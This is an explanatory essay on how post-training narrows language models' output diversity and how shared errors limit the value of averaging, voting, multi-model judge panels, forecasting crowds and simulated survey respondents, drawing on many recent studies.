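A model with less varied output can still write better stories. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to compare stories by the fully post-trained Olmo 3 models with the base model's, all written from prompts in the WritingPrompts collection. It chose the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, for both the Think and Instruct lines. But the post-trained models scored 63% lower than the base model on diversity in the same task (a Vendi score of 2.6 against 6.9).

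Each comparison used one story from each model, so the win rate would have been just as high if a post-trained model had written the same good story 16 times. Suppose, for simplicity, that the kinds of story were equally common and completely distinct. Two users with the same prompt would get the same kind of story 14% of the time from the base model and 38% of the time from a post-trained one. Both users might still be happier with the post-trained model.

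The 97% may overstate the improvement. The low sampling temperature of 0.6 may have made the base model's stories repetitive, and a model judge may favour predictable prose. West and Potts's human judges also tended to rank the base model's poems low, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, but their favourite poem in one contest came from the base model.

### Scores on creativity tests

Psychologists' tests of creative thinking usually score one person's answers at a time. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave two such tests to 14 models in February and March 2025 (*Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*). In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker must list ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning, and the score is the average distance between them. In the Alternative Uses Task, the test-taker must list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick, and an automatic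 scorer rates their originality.

On the word task, the models averaged the 60th percentile of human results, but one model averaged only the 23rd and three averaged above the 80th. Results also varied within models. GPT-4.5 beat the average person in 94 of 100 attempts and fell below average in the other six. On the uses task, every model did better than the average person, averaging between the 66th and 78th percentiles, but only three of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the level of the top 10% of people. These scores describe an earlier generation of models.

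Variation in scores is different from variation in content, so it doesn't contradict the evidence of collapse. A model could give the same ten unrelated words in every call and get the same excellent score each time, with no stochastic diversity. The word task is closer to a request for ten random numbers in one reply, since the model can avoid what it has already written.

### Adding randomness from outside

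If a model's poor random choices limit its creative range, randomness from another source should widen it. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on small artificial tasks in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. One task imitates wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the link, sneakers, before writing the question. In the artificial version, a model learns a network of parents and children from examples, then has to write new triplets of two siblings followed by their parent, so it has to choose the parent before it writes the first sibling.

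The researchers could score these tasks exactly:

creativity = (number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training data) / (total number of outputs)

If 60 of 100 outputs are valid and new, but they include only 20 different ones, the score is 0.20.

Nagarajan and colleagues placed a string of random characters, called a seed, before each training example, and gave the trained model a new seed for each output. The seeds were unrelated to the examples. The researchers then had the model always choose the most likely token, so the seed was the only source of variation. The outputs still varied, and seeds worked at least as well as temperature sampling. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, temperature sampling without seeds scored almost zero. This is strong evidence that a source of randomness can produce creative variety.

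Nagarajan and colleagues don't fully understand why meaningless seeds help. They suggest that a seed lets the model commit to one idea at the start, whereas a model that relies on random draws at each token has to keep many ideas open. The method needs special training, and in two tasks with a small GPT-2 model its advantage depended on top-k sampling. It may not carry over to realistic writing.

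In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a model's stories more varied without extra training. The model first names the decisions that will shape a story, such as its setting and main character. It lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. For each later decision, the model lists options that suit the choices so far, and the generator picks again. Once every decision is made, the model writes the story.

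The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.8, with 128 stories per prompt. The score is the Vendi score averaged over eight story features, such as genre and tone. It counts only stories whose quality score was above 95% of the average for the model's ordinary stories.

| How the model plans a story | Variety |
|---|---|
| Full method | 10.08 |
| Options for each decision ignore earlier choices | 8.40 |
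| The model lists complete plans instead of separate decisions | 8.20 |
| The model makes each decision without listing options | 7.50 |
| The model picks from its own list "at random" | 6.75 |

The last row is in effect a randomness test inside a creative task. The model's picks were far from uniform, clustering around the middle of its lists, and the stories were a third less varied than when the random number generator made the picks. Poor random choice can therefore reduce creative range, at least when a model plans by choosing from lists.

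On everyday chat requests, Geng and colleagues also tried giving Opus only a random string to guide its answer, a technique from Misaki and Akiba. This helped much less than the full method, which covered as wide a range in about seven answers as the string did in 256. A model without special training seems to benefit more when the randomness selects between meaningful options.

### Can a number test measure creative range?

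In West and Potts's experiments, the base model was best at both generating random numbers and writing original poems. That comparison covers only three versions of one model, and originality isn't the same as diversity. The story experiment with Opus gives a better reason to expect some connection between number choice and creative work, because a model that often picks the same number may also often reuse the same setting or plot. A low score on a number test is a reason to check for such repetition.

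A high score is much less informative, because number tests measure how evenly a model chooses among options that the prompt has already defined, and a writer also has to come up with the options. A fair die would pass every test of uniformity even though it can't invent anything, and a good novelist asked for a random number may answer 7, as many people do.

Suppose one model can produce three plots and uses them equally often. Another can produce twenty, but uses one of them 70% of the time and the other nineteen equally often. The first model chooses more evenly, yet its effective number of plots is 3 and the second's is 4.5. If a random number generator chose the plots, the second model's effective number would rise to 20, while the first's would still be 3.

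## What narrowing does to ensembles of opinions

Many applications collect many answers from language models. Forecasters ask a model for the same probability several times and average the replies. Programs that solve mathematics problems return the most common of several answers, developers have several models vote on which text is better, and social scientists have one model fill in a questionnaire as hundreds of different people. These methods only help if the answers differ, because identical answers all contain the same mistakes.

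### What averaging removes

Suppose a model estimates a quantity, such as the height of a building. Its answer number i is:

x(i) = t + b + e(i)

Here t is the true value, b is an error that all the model's answers to this question share, and e(i) is noise from random sampling. Averaging n answers reduces the noise but not b. If both errors average zero over many questions and have variances B and N, the mean squared error of the average is B + N/n.

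The correlation between the errors of two answers is r = B / (B + N), and n answers are as accurate as this many independent ones:

effective number of answers in the ensemble = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

At r = 0.5, a hundred answers are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and even a million would count for less than 1/r, or 2. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, take the formula from survey research, where it corrects for interviewing several people from the same household. Independent calls can't influence each other, so their errors on any one question are uncorrelated. The errors are correlated when measured across many questions, because a model tends to get nearly all its answers right on some questions and nearly all wrong on others.

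Values of r at 0.5 and above do occur. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models repeatedly judged whether the same responses were correct. Ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. Even with endless ratings, the equivalent number would level off at between 1.13 (r = 0.88) and 1.99 (r = 0.50).

The table shows what post-training might do to an imaginary model.

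| | Shared error (B) | Noise (N) | r | 100 answers are worth | Squared error, one answer | Squared error, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Training removes noise | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Training removes noise and shared error | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Collapse pushes r towards 1, but a high r isn't bad in itself. In the second row, the average of 100 answers is as accurate as before, and a single answer is now nearly as good. The user loses the benefit of repeated sampling, and also loses disagreement as a warning, since close agreement can make a wrong estimate look certain. In the third row, averaging adds just as little, but every answer is much closer to the truth. Adding random noise to each answer would lower r without improving the average.

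People's habits when they invent random series differ enough to identify individuals, so pooling many people's series cancels some of those habits, though not common ones such as the preference for 7. If all the answers come from one model, they share all of that model's habits, so pooling them doesn't cancel those habits.

### Voting on the right answer

Unlike an average, a vote picks the most common answer, so it can succeed even if the model is usually wrong, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites an early result in which Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with one written solution each and 74.4% with a vote over 40 solutions each.

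Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A vote over 64 replies is then right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this happens to small models on most hard science questions, and that neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's token entropy identifies which questions are affected.

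Karouzos and colleagues measured how much voting improves accuracy before and after post-training. On GSM8K, a vote over 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by 0.4%. Even if the 24% is in percentage points, voting would raise the base model's accuracy only from 56% to about 80%, below the 93% that Think reaches with a single answer.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's tiny gain from voting to its near-identical correct answers. At least part of the reason is that its accuracy was already high, which left little room to improve. Their comparison on algebra problems avoids this difficulty, because a model trained only with reinforcement learning and the Think model without its written reasoning both got about 49% right. Voting added 15% for the reinforcement learning model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7% for Think. On TruthfulQA,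 whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy.

Disagreement between samples can help identify unreliable answers even when voting barely improves accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks. Voting over three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, although they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, the runs agreed on a wrong answer. Narrowing should weaken this filter, because a fully collapsed model gives the same answer every time, whether it is right or wrong.

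### Averaging one model's forecasts

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs differ only by independent noise, averaging endless runs would bring the score to about 0.141, so ten runs capture nearly all the available gain. Averaging improved consistency much more. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, and the squared violation of this rule fell by 76%.

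### Different models with the same mistakes

Different models also share errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public collections of multiple-choice results and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guesses |
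|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. But random guessing is a weak baseline. Exam writers choose tempting wrong options, so two students who had never met would also agree more often than chance.

The practical harm can still be large. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

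Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs, with each of 20 firms interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement among the models is presumably justified, since some applicants fit the job badly, but if the models all misjudge an applicant in the same way, every firm rejects that person.

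### Crowds of forecasting models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' Brier scores (lower is better) were between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the site's human community.

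Some of the 0.77 correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have an error correlation of 1, although neither had made an avoidable mistake. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the human figures use the same measure and similar questions.

The same problem affects football forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging the forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Good forecasters should largely agree about which team is stronger, so the high correlation may reflect shared knowledge as well as shared error.

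An exact identity connects disagreement with the benefit of averaging. For forecasts p(i) with average m and outcome y:

(m − y)² = average of (p(i) − y)² − average of (p(i) − m)²

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The averaged forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. If the models had given the same probability, averaging would not have reduced the error. But more disagreement doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate, because moving a forecast away from the others can also move it away from the truth.

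Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The forecasts came from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to forecast, all using evidence gathered in advance. They tried all 101 combinations with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best had two forecasts from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

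Grok ranked third in individual accuracy, yet it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. These differences are small, come from 113 questions, and have no confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it.

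A larger crowd did worse in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which tested 15 models without web search on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from older questions scored 0.241.

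The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were more independent (a rank correlation of 0.48), while the weights were almost unrelated to individual accuracy (−0.08). Douven concludes that the gain comes from diversity. With only 15 models, however, a correlation of 0.48 could be chance, and a Brier score of 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 for constant 50% forecasts. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the regression may mostly have corrected for overconfident forecasts. Human traders did much better. Even when Douven used the market's price from the date each model's training data ended, the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

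### Panels of judges

Developers often use several models as judges in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

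The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel of nine was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that judges with the same individual strengths but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

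Raising the judges' temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number at 2.2, and having them reason in writing first lowered it to 1.9. Using judges from different companies barely helped, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors included judges from two companies.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The comparison with models favours people, because the human majority also defines what counts as an error. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" were minority opinions. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

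Shared mistakes also distort model rankings. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grading model, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

### Simulated survey respondents

Forecasters use the spread of answers to get an accurate average, but survey researchers also want to know the spread itself. Simulated respondents often get the averages roughly right but the spread wrong.

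In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average answers of simulated respondents ranked 22 questions fairly well (a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking), but the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. Training the model on an earlier round of the survey helped it rank the questions by how much people disagreed, but it still underestimated the disagreement. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) compared three models with human participants and found much less variance in the models' answers under every prompt and temperature. Adding material from interviews with the participants increased the variance somewhat.

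*Beyond Averages* (2026) used unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on how Korean shoppers buy instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. Models reproduced which promotions people preferred, but not how widely the quantities varied or how often someone bought an unusually large number. A shop that planned its stock from the simulation might be unprepared for these large purchases.

Too little variance also creates false confidence. A survey's margin of error is proportional to the standard deviation of its answers, so simulated respondents with a quarter of the real variance would give a margin half as wide as it should be. More calls to the model would narrow the margin further without reducing the error its answers share. Asking the model to describe the whole population in one call may work better, as it did when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about American opinion surveys.

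### Variety within and between simulated people

Low total variance doesn't show whether simulated people hold similar views or each person's answers just vary little. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate the two in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* by comparing how much each simulated individual varies with how much individuals differ from each other. They tested five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had been through preference training, which they call alignment, and the other had not, or had been through one fewer round.

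They created the individuals either by raising the temperature to 1.5 or 2.0, or by putting a different text before each question. This text was a persona (race, gender, home town, age and occupation) or an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, with its words in their original order or shuffled.

#### Colours

In the first task, 150 simulated individuals named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did so twice. Human participants had done the same by clicking on one of 88 colours. For each word, the score compares the distance between an individual's own two colours with the average distance between different individuals' colours:

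d = average over individuals of |own distance − distance between individuals| / √2

People scored 15.82. The two colours a person chose for the same word were usually closer to each other than to another person's choice, as one would expect if each person has their own idea of the word. No model came close to the human score. Preference training lowered the models' score by a further 0.495 on average, a small but statistically clear effect. Gemma was an exception when the simulated individuals were created by temperature. Different prompts raised the score more than higher temperatures did.

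The formula doesn't fully separate individuality from noise. Suppose everyone chooses red or blue by tossing a coin, and the colours are 40 units apart. An individual's two choices are 0 or 40 units apart, while the average distance between individuals is 20, so the difference is always 20 and d is 14.1. This population has no individuality, yet it scores nearly as high as the human participants. A fall in d after preference training could therefore mean the answers became less noisy, not that the simulated people became more alike in their views.

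#### Animals and politicians

The second task asked up to 1,800 simulated individuals questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

Most models scored far lower. Murthy and colleagues conclude that no model reached human diversity, although they report that a few models without preference training matched the human baseline here. Preference training lowered the probability by 0.079 on average. The models also showed no more variety for politicians than for animals, perhaps because developers train them to be careful about politics.

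Two people gave the same judgement about half the time, and two simulated individuals did so about as often or less. But the simulated individuals' disagreements didn't form consistent groups, as they would if some thought of a politician mainly by party and others by personality. In the equation for averages, their disagreements were therefore noise rather than differences in point of view.

The study provides narrower evidence about post-training than its title suggests. Murthy and colleagues excluded the only base model, Llama 2, from both tasks because it gave too many invalid replies. The remaining comparisons show how preference training affects models that had already learned to follow instructions. All the models were small and are now old.

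### What a number test could add

Asking a model for a random number a hundred times costs very little, because each reply is only a few tokens long. If the model gives the same number almost every time, a user has reason to suspect that its repeated forecasts or simulated respondents will be near-copies too. This test could be a useful first check when choosing among many models, or after a developer updates one. But once a user has chosen a task, asking some of the actual questions ten times each would directly measure how much the answers vary.

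Measuring the shared error requires questions with known answers, so neither check can do it. Number picks also can't show whether two models will make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.59, the second highest of all 36 pairs. Yet in Jang and colleagues' test with numbers from 1 to 100, GPT-4o mostly answered 42 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answered 47.
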